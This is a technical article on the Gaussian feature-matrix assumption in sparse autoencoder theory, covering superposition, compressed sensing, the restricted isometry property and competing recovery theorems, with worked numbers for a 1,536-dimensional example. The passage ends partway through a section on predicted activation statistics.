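# Gaussian feature matrices in the theory of sparse autoencoders, and how well they fit real language models

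## Sparse autoencoders and the model of activations behind the theory

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a large language model. It is meant to split those activations, which are long lists of numbers with no evident meaning, into features that each stand for one recognisable concept. Researchers used SAEs for some time without proof that the features they found were the ones a model really contains. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, gave what they believe is the first such guarantee. They proved that one particular training method finds every true feature if the data satisfy stated statistical assumptions. One assumption is that the entries of the matrix holding the true features are independent standard Gaussian numbers, meaning that each entry is a separate random draw from the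 bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

Nobody expects training on text to produce concepts by random draw. The theorem's practical value therefore depends on how far real models' internals depart from the Gaussian assumption, and on whether the training method still finds the features when they do.

### Activation vectors and superposition

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It starts with one vector per token, and each layer adds further vectors to that token's vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this running sum as the residual stream. Attention blocks add information from the current and earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks add the result of a computation on the token's own vector. The activation vector,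 x, is the list of d numbers that represents one token at a chosen layer, where d is the width of the model. Researchers can record it from either the running sum or the output of a single block.

The natural place to look for single numbers with their own meanings is among a model's neurons, the values right after the nonlinear step in each feed-forward block. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons in the networks studied cleanly match one concept, but that this seems to be rare in large language models. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that is active for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

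Ferrando and colleagues present two explanations, both of which assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. When the concept is present with some strength, the activation vector contains that multiple of a fixed vector, called the feature. The first explanation is that features may not line up with the coordinate axes, so one feature spreads over many neurons and one neuron picks up a little of many features. A suitable rotation of the axes could undo this if it were the only problem. The second explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features (n) than it has dimensions (d). Rotation cannot then give each feature its own axis, because there are only d axes for n features.

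Superposition works because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a d-dimensional space grows exponentially with d, even though at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. Elhage and colleagues explain that this causes interference, because the features overlap slightly and one active feature looks like faint traces of others. If only a few features are active at a time, the traces stay small and a nonlinear step can filter them out. They demonstrated this in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, training kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, training kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

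That result comes from a tiny network with invented data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of it generalises. Superposition in language models remains a hypothesis with some support, including evidence Ferrando and colleagues cite from simple classifiers applied to the early layers of one model. The pentagon is also a hint that features may be represented differently depending on their importance or frequency. Rare features can share space with little interference, while *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others.

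### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE takes in an activation vector and tries to return the same vector, but it must pass through a wide hidden layer in which only a few units are active. Each hidden unit is a latent (Chen and colleagues call it a neuron, which invites confusion with the neurons of the language model). There are M latents, with M much larger than d. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, the output is

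f(x) = b₀ + Σₘ aₘ · φ( wₘ · (x − b₀) + bₘ ) · wₘ

The SAE's encoder first subtracts a shared offset b₀ from the input to centre the data. Each latent m then takes the inner product of the result with its weight vector wₘ and adds its own bias bₘ, which gives its pre-activation. The encoder applies a nonlinearity φ to the pre-activation. This is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a latent is active only when its pre-activation is positive. In the decoder, each active latent contributes a multiple of wₘ, with an output scale aₘ, and the SAE sums these contributions and adds b₀ back.

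The same vector wₘ both detects a feature and rebuilds it. Many SAEs instead use separate encoder and decoder matrices, which Ferrando and colleagues present as the standard form. In those SAEs, the features come from the rows of the decoder.

Training lowers the reconstruction loss, ½‖f(x) − x‖², averaged over many tokens. This alone doesn't make the code sparse, because a network with more latents than dimensions can copy its input in many ways with most latents active. The L1 method adds a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of all latent activations, each weighted by the length of its weight vector. The penalty turns latents off, but it also shrinks the activations of those that should be on, so the SAE underestimates how strongly features are present. The TopK method avoids the penalty by keeping the K largest activations for each token and setting the rest to zero, but it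 uses the same K for every token, however complex the content. Chen and colleagues add that TopK results vary a good deal with the random seed. Their own method leaves the loss unchanged and adjusts each bias until the latent is active on a chosen share of tokens, the target activation frequency p.

### The data model X = HV

To prove that an SAE finds the true features, a theorist needs data in which true features exist. Chen and colleagues motivate their model with a sentence about a detective who finds a muddy footprint near a broken window. Somewhere in the network, the activation vector would be a sum of a "muddy footprint" vector and a "broken window" vector, each with a nonnegative strength. Stack the activation vectors of N tokens as rows and the sum becomes a product of matrices:

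X = HV

Here X is the N by d matrix of observable activation vectors. V is the n by d feature matrix, with one true feature per row. H is the N by n coefficient matrix, and each row gives the features present in one token and their strengths. The entries of H are nonnegative, and each row has at most s nonzero entries. The number s is called the sparsity, although a smaller s means sparser data. The SAE has to recover V from X alone.

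A case with three features in two dimensions fits on paper. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colours, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other. Suppose one token contains red and green at strength 1, and another contains blue at strength 1:

| Token | Row of H (red, green, blue) | Activation vector x |
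|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The three arrows sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths never changes x. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) therefore have the same vector, (1/3, 0). Limiting each token to two colours removes this ambiguity, because salmon needs all three. The ban on negative strengths is also needed, because without it token A could also be blue at strength −1.

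An SAE whose three weight vectors equal the three features, with biases of zero and output scales of one, reconstructs token B exactly and token A in the right direction but at half the length. For token B, the inner products are −0.5, −0.5 and 1, so only the blue latent is active. For token A, they are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the red and green latents are correctly active, but each at half the true strength because red and green overlap negatively. In a larger feature matrix, some overlaps are positive and activate latents whose features are absent. A negative bias reduces this problem by pushing small positive inner products below zero, where the ReLU removes them.

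In this example V was known beforehand. When V is unknown, no method can fully determine it from X. Swapping two rows of V and the matching columns of H leaves X unchanged, so the order of the features is arbitrary. Doubling a feature vector and halving its coefficients also leaves X unchanged, so only the feature's direction can be recovered, and its length must be set by convention. An earlier version under the same title, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), discusses a third ambiguity, splitting, in which a feature for dogs might be recovered as several features for breeds. A weighted sum of the breed features gives the original direction, and that version's definition of a correct answer allows for this.

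The model also allows a trivial solution that fits any data matrix by treating every token as its own feature, with V equal to X and a single 1 in each row of H. This solution is perfectly sparse but useless. Chen and colleagues exclude it by requiring incoherence, which means that any two feature vectors must have a small cosine similarity. Two tokens that share one of three equally strong features have a cosine similarity of about 1/3, which is too large.

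Chen and colleagues count a feature as recovered when at least one latent has a weight vector whose cosine similarity with it is close to 1. Every feature must have a matching latent, but any number of other latents may match no feature. This criterion requires synthetic data, where the experimenter has constructed V and so knows the true features. The true V of a real model is unknown, so Chen and colleagues instead check, as a proxy, whether SAEs trained from different random seeds learn the same directions.

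### Where a Gaussian can enter

Papers in this literature use "Gaussian" to describe different objects, and an assumption about one of them implies little about the others.

- The feature matrix V. Chen and colleagues draw each of its n × d entries independently from the standard bell curve. All features then come from the same distribution, whether they stand for a common function word or an obscure technical term.
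- The coefficients H. In a Bernoulli-Gaussian model, a coin flip decides whether a feature is present and a Gaussian draw sets its strength. Chen and colleagues mention an analysis of this kind from 2012 by Spielman, Wang and Wright. Such strengths are negative half of the time, which the nonnegative H of the SAE theory forbids. In its simplest form that theory gives all s present features the same strength, 1/√s.
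- The activation vectors x. Here the claim concerns data: over many tokens, the vectors form a cloud with the shape of a multivariate bell curve. Anyone with the model can check it.
- Noise. A theorist can add a small Gaussian error to every activation vector, to stand for whatever the features leave out. The model X = HV has no such term.
- The initial weights of the SAE. Chen and colleagues start every weight vector at a random point on the unit sphere, which amounts to drawing a Gaussian vector and scaling it to length one. This is a choice by the person who trains the SAE and assumes nothing about the language model.

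The recovery theorem assumes that the feature matrix V is Gaussian. This is easy to confuse with the claim that the activations x are Gaussian, because X = HV relates the two and because the proof shows that the latents' pre-activations are approximately normal during the few training steps it covers. A Gaussian V means that the whole matrix is drawn once from a Gaussian distribution, before any token is processed. The distribution of activations describes how x varies from token to token with V fixed, and it depends on H as much as on V. If every token contained exactly one feature, for example, all activation vectors would lie on n rays from the origin, so their distribution would not be Gaussian even if V were. Evidence about whether real activations are Gaussian therefore cannot by itself refute or establish a Gaussian V.

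### Sizes for a concrete case

An example with d = 1,536 dimensions and n = 65,536 features will make the later arguments easier to follow. This d is the width of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters to which Chen and colleagues attached their SAEs. This n is the larger of the two values in their main simulations, though those simulations paired it with dimensions below 256. The example has about 43 features per dimension, and its Gaussian V consists of about 100 million independent draws.

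The simulations set the sparsity to s = 3, meaning that three features are present in each token. If all features are equally common, each then occurs in about one token in 21,800, or roughly 4,600 times in the 100 million tokens on which Chen and colleagues trained. Three is very few compared with the number of active latents in SAEs trained on real models. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the TopK setting ranged from 50 to 600 active latents per token. A second useful value, s = 100, is closer to practice and makes each feature occur in about one token in 655. Even this comparison is loose, because K counts the latents an SAE may use rather than the features present.

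The true n is unknown for Qwen2.5-1.5B, as it is for every other language model. Chen and colleagues treat it as unknown in their definition of a correct answer, and expect it to vary with the architecture and the location in the network. The SAEs in their experiments had about 66,000 latents, which is close to 65,536, but that number is a design choice, not an estimate of how many concepts the model holds.

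## Where the Gaussian assumption comes from, and what other theories assume

Mathematicians used Gaussian matrices in recovery proofs long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Much of the relevant theory comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that studies how to reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. This is possible if the signal is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. In the notation of X = HV, the signal is one row h of H, the measurements form the activation vector x = hV, and V is known. Training an SAE is harder because V is unknown too. But even if the SAE had learned every feature exactly, finding which features each token contains would still be a compressed-sensing problem.

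### Sparse recovery with a known matrix

In the example with 65,536 features in 1,536 dimensions, an activation vector supplies 1,536 equations for 65,536 unknown strengths. Infinitely many codes h satisfy them, and we want the one with few nonzero entries. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, note that finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an efficient method that works for every matrix. They studied a substitute called basis pursuit, which can be solved efficiently and picks the solution with the smallest sum of absolute strengths. The question is when that solution is the true sparse code.

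The answer depends on how close the features are to being perpendicular. The simplest measure is the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two features. A computer can find it by checking all 2.1 billion pairs in the example. However, coherence only loosely limits how larger groups of features overlap, because small overlaps can add up. The inner products of s features of length one form an s by s table, the Gram matrix. Its smallest and largest eigenvalues are the minimum and maximum squared lengths of combinations of these features whose squared strengths sum to one. The diagonal entries are 1 and the others are at most μ in size, so a standard bound places every eigenvalue within (s − 1)μ of 1. If μ is 0.15, the eigenvalues for any six features are at least 0.25, but the bound can't rule out that some combination of eight features cancels to zero.

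The restricted isometry property (RIP) puts the condition on groups directly. Candes and Tao define the constant δₛ as the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖c₁v₁ + … + cₛvₛ‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖c‖²

holds for every choice of s features v₁, …, vₛ and every list c of s strengths. An isometry is a map that preserves lengths, and a matrix has the RIP if it nearly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. Perpendicular features of length one have δₛ = 0. With more features than dimensions some combinations must cancel, but δₛ can still be small if all of those combinations involve many features.

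This condition makes sparse codes unique. If two different codes, each with at most s nonzero entries, gave the same x, the matrix would map their difference to zero. That difference has at most 2s nonzero entries, so this is impossible when δ₂ₛ is below 1. Candes and Tao proved that basis pursuit returns the true code under a stricter condition, that δₛ + δ₂ₛ + δ₃ₛ is below 1. Each result holds for every matrix that meets its condition, with no probability involved.

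The red, green and blue arrows of the earlier colour example fail this test because they sum to zero, which makes δ₃ at least 1. Codes with at most two colours were still unique in that example, because strengths could not be negative. The RIP covers codes of either sign, so it is stricter than necessary for a theory with nonnegative coefficients.

### Why Gaussian matrices qualify

Gaussian matrices come up in the search for matrices that have the RIP. Candes and Tao use a matrix with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d, so that each feature has a length close to one. The standard Gaussian V of the SAE theory is this matrix multiplied by √d, so its features have the same directions.

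The first step considers one fixed group of s features. Random matrix theory shows that combining these features stretches or shrinks a code by a factor roughly between 1 − √(s/d) and 1 + √(s/d). The probability that the largest factor exceeds 1 + √(s/d) by more than t is at most e^(−dt²/2), apart from a small correction that vanishes as d grows. The same bound applies to the probability that the smallest factor falls more than t below 1 − √(s/d). The second step covers all groups by multiplying this probability by the number of groups. There are a great many groups, but the probability of failure for each shrinks exponentially with d.

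In the running example with three features per token, uniqueness requires the bound to hold for every group of six features, and there are about 1.1 × 10²⁶ such groups. With t = 0.3, the probability that the bound fails for one group is at most about 10⁻³⁰. Multiplying by the number of groups, and doubling to cover both directions, gives a total failure probability of at most about 1 in 5,000. If no group fails, every combination of six features has a squared length between 0.41 and 1.86 times that of its code, ignoring the small correction. So δ₆ is below 1, and any two different codes with three features give different activation vectors.

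At 100 features per token, the same calculation no longer shows that different codes give activation vectors a useful distance apart, and that distance matters once there is any noise or error. There are so many groups of 200 features that t has to exceed 1.3, which pushes the lower limit on the stretching factor below zero. The codes are still unique, because any 1,536 Gaussian vectors in 1,536 dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1.

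In general, the argument allows s to grow in proportion to d, up to a factor of log(n/d). This is much better than the guarantees for some structured matrices. Candes and Tao review earlier results for features that form two orthogonal bases, which allowed at most 0.914√d nonzero entries, or about 35 when d is 1,536. Donoho had already shown that for Gaussian matrices with twice as many columns as rows, the number of nonzero entries could be a fixed fraction of n, but did not give the fraction. Candes and Tao calculated explicit values, which were tiny. With n = 2d, their theorem covers codes with at most 0.023 per cent of entries nonzero.

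Their simulations did far better than the theorem guarantees. With 1,024 features in 512 dimensions, basis pursuit recovered the code every time as long as no more than about 17 per cent of the entries, or roughly 170 features, were nonzero. At that size, the theorem's fraction comes to a quarter of one feature. The gap arises largely because the proof has to cover even the worst group of features, while a typical token contains an ordinary group. Candes and Tao call their bounds overly pessimistic.

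### The difficulty of checking a given matrix

A theorist who assumes a Gaussian matrix can establish the RIP with very little extra work. There is no comparable shortcut for showing that a particular matrix has it. The definition covers every group of s features, and the running example has about 4.7 × 10¹³ groups of three and more than 10³²³ groups of 100.

No efficient algorithm can tell in general whether a matrix has the restricted isometry property, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012), in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, proved that an efficient test would also solve the subset sum problem, which asks whether some numbers on a list add up to a target. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property, and Related Concepts in Compressed Sensing* (2012) also proves hardness,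 using the problem of deciding whether a matrix has a small set of linearly dependent columns. According to *Approximately Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (2017), it is NP-hard even to estimate the range of parameters for which a matrix has the property to better than some constant accuracy.

These results concern the worst case, so some matrices can still be easy to check. For example, the eigenvalue bound above shows that a matrix with very low coherence has the property. The results also explain why theorists so often draw the matrix at random, because they can calculate the probability that a random matrix has the property even if nobody can efficiently confirm it for the one they drew.

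Assuming a Gaussian matrix is reasonable in compressed sensing, because the engineer who designs the measuring device can choose the matrix. *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2004) presents random measurement as a scheme that works for signals that are sparse in any fixed basis. In SAE theory, the language model's training determines the matrix V and the experimenter cannot choose it, so assuming that V is Gaussian is a claim about what training produces.

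### Dictionary learning, where the matrix is unknown

Dictionary learning is the older name for the problem SAEs address, which is to find both V and H given X. The dictionary is the feature matrix. Traditional algorithms alternate between estimating the codes with the dictionary fixed and updating the dictionary with the codes fixed. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, observe that these methods often have guarantees but don't scale to the millions or billions of tokens on which researchers train SAEs.

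Theorists can make assumptions about both the dictionary and the coefficients, and they don't always treat the same matrix as random. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) apply the Gaussian assumption to the coefficients. Their polynomial-time algorithm recovers both matrices when the coefficients are sparse enough. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014), and Agarwal and colleagues, assume that the dictionary is incoherent, a geometric condition that doesn't require random entries. According to Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Gribonval and Schnass (2010) derived conditions for a local optimum without assuming how the data are generated, for dictionaries with exactly as many features as dimensions.

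If two features always occur together in the same proportion, no method can separate them, because X contains only their sum. Random coefficients in H prevent this by supplying many different combinations of features. Randomness in V keeps the feature directions apart, so that different combinations produce distinguishable values of x. A Gaussian V therefore does not guarantee enough variety in the data, and Chen and colleagues still need assumptions about H.

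### Four theories of sparse autoencoders

SAEs add a third object, the encoder, which must compute each code in one pass. Recent theories make different assumptions about all three objects and address different questions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask whether the true features minimise the reconstruction loss. Nelson and colleagues ask when two separately trained SAEs must agree, whether or not they have found the true features. Dorrell asks what properties an optimal dictionary must have, whatever the data.

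| Theory | Features (V) | Coefficients (H) | Encoder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Independent standard Gaussian entries | Nonnegative, at most s features per token | Shares weights with the decoder; training adjusts the biases | The training method finds every feature |
| Cui and colleagues | No two features have a positive inner product | Features occur independently, with a probability that tends to zero | Shares weights with the decoder; no biases | The true features minimise the loss |
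| Nelson and colleagues | The learned dictionary nearly preserves lengths for combinations that occur | Varied combinations; no two latents always occur together | Any encoder with a small reconstruction error | Two trained SAEs nearly agree |
| Dorrell | No assumption | Nonnegative | None; the codes are free variables | Conditions that every local optimum must meet |

Dorrell also mentions Tang and colleagues (2025), who show that only the true features minimise an approximate loss that is valid for sufficiently sparse data.

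### Assumptions about the features

Cui and colleagues make the strictest assumption about geometry. Their result on full recovery requires that no two features have a positive inner product, so the angle between any two must be at least 90 degrees. They base this requirement on the geometric arrangements of features that Elhage and colleagues found in small networks.

Under this condition, d dimensions can hold at most 2d features. Suppose v is a feature of length one, and we remove the component along v from every other feature. The inner product of two features a and b changes from a·b to a·b − (a·v)(b·v). Since a·v and b·v are both zero or negative, their product is zero or positive, so the new inner product still isn't positive. Only a feature directly opposite v becomes zero. Each such step therefore uses up one dimension and at most two features, which gives the limit of 2d. In the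 running example this is 3,072 features, far short of 65,536. The assumption allows only mild superposition, and it excludes a Gaussian V of any realistic size, in which about half of all pairs have a positive inner product.

Cui and colleagues also exceed the limit in their synthetic experiments. They trained a small network to store 200 features in 20 dimensions, where at most 40 can satisfy the condition. Unless training left 160 of the features at zero, some pairs must have overlapped positively. The SAE latents did respond to fewer true features as the data became sparser, in line with the theory, but the experiment falls outside the theorem's conditions.

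Their closed-form solution for less sparse data makes the even narrower assumption that features that share dimensions form "digons" (two opposite arrows) or polygons. In the proof, every pair within a group of p features has the inner product −1/(p − 1). Three arrows at 120 degrees satisfy this, but the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues doesn't, because its neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and have a positive cosine of 0.31.

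Nelson and colleagues relax the RIP. Their approximate version requires the dictionary to nearly preserve lengths only on sets of latents formed by combining those active on each of two independently drawn tokens. The condition concerns the SAE's learned dictionary, so it doesn't directly describe the true V, but researchers can estimate it from data.

For each token, they take the 2k latents with the largest pre-activations, where k is the number allowed to be active, since these are the most likely to interfere. Their estimate is the average squared distance from 1 of the eigenvalues of these latents' Gram matrix. With k = 40 and d = 768, independent random directions would give about 79/768, or 0.10, because the squared cosine of two random directions averages 1/d. When the true features were random unit vectors, the SAEs of Nelson and colleagues scored between 0.098 and 0.106. A standard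 TopK SAE trained on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, scored 0.183, which means the squared overlaps between the selected latents were on average about 80 per cent larger than for random directions. That is a moderate departure from the Gaussian picture, although it could come from the SAE as well as from the language model. Penalising this measure in the training loss lowered it to 0.114.

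### Assumptions about the coefficients

The recovery result of Cui and colleagues depends mainly on sparsity. They assume that each feature is absent with the same probability S, independently of the others, and full recovery holds in the limit as S approaches 1. In this limit, almost every token that contains any features contains only one. That feature's latent receives a positive input, while every other latent receives zero or less, so the ReLU sets its output to zero.

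Even an average of three features per token is far from this limit. If features occur independently, about 80 per cent of tokens then contain two or more, and at an average of 100, almost all do. The theorem requires an average well below one, which no one assumes of language models.

Outside the limit, Cui and colleagues describe two failures they call feature shrinking and feature vanishing. In their example of shrinking, two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, and the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. In their example of vanishing, three features at 120 degrees have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. They conclude that SAEs are approximation tools and cannot recover features faithfully at realistic levels of sparsity.

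The examples show only that recovery fails when small groups of features cancel. Opposite features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same activation vector x as the first feature alone at strength 0.2, so no encoder can tell the two cases apart. Likewise, the three arrows give the same vector at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 as at 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The RIP rules out this kind of cancellation. These failures come from the assumed geometry and wouldn't carry over to a Gaussian V with few features per token.

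Dorrell derives conditions that the codes must satisfy at an optimum of the L1 objective, with nonnegative codes and unit-length dictionary vectors, and makes no assumption about how the data arise. At a local optimum, no small change to the codes lowers the loss, and this restricts how two latents can relate to each other. When each of the two is sometimes inactive, the restriction can be computed from the tokens where latent 1 is off, by dividing latent 2's strength on each token by its overall average and subtracting 1. The negative of the cosine between the two latents' directions must lie between the smallest and largest of the resulting numbers.

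Two independent sparse latents easily meet this condition. While latent 1 is off, latent 2 is sometimes off, which gives −1, and sometimes at least twice its average, which gives 1 or more, so any angle between them is allowed. But suppose latent 1 stands for "dog" and latent 2 for "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the only possible value is −1 and the cosine would have to be exactly 1. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a general concept and a special case of it unless they share a direction. Dorrell uses this to explain why SAEs split broad features into narrow ones, and why a broad latent may fail to activate on words that a narrower latent represents instead.

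The directions of independent sparse features hardly matter here, so a Gaussian V would cause no problem. Dependence between features matters a great deal, and a hierarchy of concepts in H would cause problems even if the directions were perfectly random. Dorrell checked an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million ordered pairs of latents on the training dataset. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French text, German text or code. The results suggest that trained SAEs do reach dictionaries of the predicted kind, so the arrangement of learned latents partly reflects the training objective.

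The same analysis also leads to the trivial solution in which every token is its own feature. If a token activates two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing in the token's direction can represent it equally well with less total activation, which lowers the L1 penalty. With enough latents, the best dictionary therefore has one for every direction in which the data lie. The L1 penalty thus pushes a sufficiently wide SAE towards a solution that the incoherence requirement excludes.

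Nelson and colleagues assume that the codes vary, as is usual in dictionary learning. Any two latents must sometimes occur apart, and the strengths within each observed combination must vary enough to fill a region. If the dictionary also satisfies the approximate RIP and the reconstruction error is small on almost every token, then two trained SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and signs of the latents, and the difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The TopK SAE on Pythia-160M left about 17 per cent of the squared length of the normalised activation vectors unexplained, so it is unclear how much agreement the theorem guarantees in practice.

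### What the encoder adds

A good dictionary doesn't guarantee good codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally accurately but activates different latents on some share of the inputs. Two SAEs could therefore have the same feature directions but identify different features in the same token.

Even when the codes are well determined, a simple encoder may miss them. Nelson and colleagues generated data from 4,096 random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, whose directions are distributed like those of Gaussian features. The codes had positive and negative strengths, and the SAEs used an activation function that allows both signs. To compare training runs, they divided the number of active latents the runs shared by the number active in either run. The SAEs' own encoders scored 0.49. With the same learned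 dictionaries, a slower algorithm that searches for the best code step by step scored 0.91. An encoder that refines its answer over five steps raised the SAEs' score to 0.997.

On real activations from Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder lowered the reconstruction error but made the runs agree less, even though it had almost solved the problem for random features. The agreement score was 0.38, against 0.53 for the comparable model with an ordinary encoder. Nelson and colleagues suspect an optimisation problem.

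Cui and colleagues' closed-form solution runs into a difficulty because their encoder has no biases and their loss has no sparsity penalty. An SAE with 2d latents can assign two to each coordinate axis, one pointing in each direction. One latent then passes the positive part of the coordinate and the other passes the negative part, so the SAE copies every input with zero loss without finding any features. By contrast, an SAE holding the three colour features reconstructs the red and green token at only half its length. So the true features can't minimise the loss in that case once the SAE has 2d latents, although the theorem as stated allows any number from n upwards. A TopK rule with K well below d would block the copying solution, but the main proofs are for the ReLU. In the limit of extreme sparsity, both the true features and the copying solution reach zero loss. Their uniqueness result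 applies only when the number of latents equals n, which is unknown for a real model.

Cui and colleagues have a more durable result about the loss itself. When the SAE's weights equal the true features, the reconstruction loss differs from the error in the codes by

(h − ĥ)(VVᵀ − I)(h − ĥ)ᵀ

where h is the true code, ĥ the SAE's code, and VVᵀ − I the table of overlaps between features of length one. With perpendicular features the two errors are equal. With overlapping ones, a mistake in the code can cancel out in the reconstruction, so a low loss is weaker evidence of a correct code. Cui and colleagues try to reduce the gap by giving more weight in the loss to dimensions that appear to mix fewer features. On Pythia-160M this raised an automated interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average, which is a modest gain on a proxy, since nobody can measure the true code.

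These theories describe where the minimum of a loss lies, or what holds once training has gone well, but they don't show that training reaches that minimum or succeeds. Chen and colleagues follow the weights from a random start through training, which helps explain their stronger assumption about V. A proof about training must track how each latent's weights relate to every feature at every step, and a bound on pairwise overlaps gives little help with that.

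### Why theorists choose a Gaussian V

Gaussian feature matrices make the features incoherent with high probability as long as d is large compared with the logarithm of n, so a theorist doesn't have to assume incoherence separately. Other random matrices would do this too. Candes and Tao expected similar results for matrices built from randomly selected waves, which are also faster to compute with.

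A Gaussian matrix also has no preferred direction. Rotating it gives another matrix with the same distribution, and Candes and Tao used this invariance to show that the basis in which a signal is sparse makes no difference to random measurements. For an SAE, this makes all starting directions equivalent. If a latent starts with any weight vector of length one, chosen independently of V, its inner products with the n features are n independent draws from the standard normal distribution.

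Finally, the tails of the bell curve are easy to calculate. A draw exceeds 4 with a probability of about 1 in 31,600, so a new latent in the running example has an inner product above 4 with about two of the 65,536 features. A theorist can use such probabilities to work out how many latents are needed for every feature to have one that starts out well aligned with it. During training, the weights come to depend on V, so the draws are no longer fresh. The proof handles this with Gaussian conditioning, a technique that splits a Gaussian matrix into the part the algorithm has already seen and a fresh, independent part.

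Like Gaussian vectors, random unit vectors have no preferred direction, but their entries are not independent because their squares must sum to one. Vectors of random signs have independent entries, but some directions are more likely than others. The Herschel-Maxwell theorem shows that a random vector with both independent entries and no preferred direction must be Gaussian, with mean zero and equal variances.

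## What a Gaussian feature matrix implies for features and activations

If a language model's features were the rows of a Gaussian matrix, its activation vectors would have several measurable properties. Deriving them also requires a model of H, because X = HV. In the main statement of their theorem, Chen and colleagues assume that each token contains exactly s features, that every set of s features is equally likely, and that each feature present has strength 1/√s. The squared strengths in each row of H therefore sum to one.

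All numbers below are calculations from these assumptions for the running example, with 65,536 features in 1,536 dimensions. None of them is a measurement.

### Lengths and angles of the features

The squared length of a Gaussian feature is the sum of the squares of d draws from the standard normal distribution. This sum has mean d = 1,536 and standard deviation √(2d) ≈ 55. The length is therefore close to √d ≈ 39.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. All 65,536 features should have lengths between about 36 and 42.

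This prediction is not useful as a test in practice, because X determines a feature's direction but not its length. It also matters little to the theory. In their simulations, Chen and colleagues draw the features uniformly from the unit sphere instead, which removes the 2 per cent variation in length and leaves the distribution of directions unchanged.

If we rotate the axes so that one feature points along axis 1, any other feature is still a vector of standard normal draws, because a Gaussian vector has no preferred direction. The cosine between the two is the second feature's first coordinate divided by its length, so it has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.026. A typical pair is therefore within 1.5 degrees of perpendicular.

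With 2.1 billion pairs, some will overlap more than that by chance. *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (2011) shows that the largest cosine approaches 2√(ln n / d) as the matrix grows. In the running example this is 0.17. A more precise result in the same paper, for the distribution of the maximum, puts the median at 0.16, an angle of about 81 degrees. Roughly 190,000 pairs have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1, so each feature has about six such neighbours. A typical feature's cosine with its closest neighbour is only 0.11.

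A Gaussian V therefore has no clusters of features for related concepts. The feature for "Monday" is no closer to the one for "Tuesday" than to the one for "carburettor", except by chance. This is probably the least plausible consequence of the assumption, but testing it requires estimates of the features, while testing the predictions about activations requires only the activations.

No arrangement of 65,536 directions in 1,536 dimensions could keep every cosine below 0.025. This limit is the Welch bound, and it follows from the table of all n² inner products between features of length one. The diagonal entries of the table are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most d of them are nonzero, because the features lie in d dimensions. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all squared inner products, and it is smallest when d eigenvalues each equal n/d. The squared inner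 products must therefore total at least n²/d. Removing the n diagonal entries and averaging over the rest gives

mean squared cosine ≥ (n − d) / (d(n − 1))

The largest squared cosine can't be below the average, and the square root of the right-hand side is 0.025.

The mean squared cosine between Gaussian features is 1/d, only about 2 per cent above this minimum, but their largest cosine is more than six times the limit. A language model that arranged its features to reduce interference could therefore have much less interference than a Gaussian matrix in the worst pairs, but only slightly less on average.

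The running example also has many more dimensions than Chen and colleagues' simulations with the same number of features, which had fewer than 256. Even at 256 dimensions, the largest cosine is about 0.4.

### The cloud of activation vectors

The next four predictions can be tested without knowing V. They are about the cloud of points that the activation vectors of many tokens form in 1,536 dimensions.

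The cloud should be centred almost exactly on zero. One way to measure this is the average cosine between the activation vectors of two randomly chosen tokens. Each of the s features in the first token has an s/n chance of appearing in the second, so two tokens share s²/n features on average. A shared feature has strength 1/√s in both tokens, so it adds about 1/s to their cosine. Pairs of different features add positive and negative amounts that nearly cancel. The average cosine is therefore about s/n, which is 0.00005 for three features per token and 0.0015 for 100.

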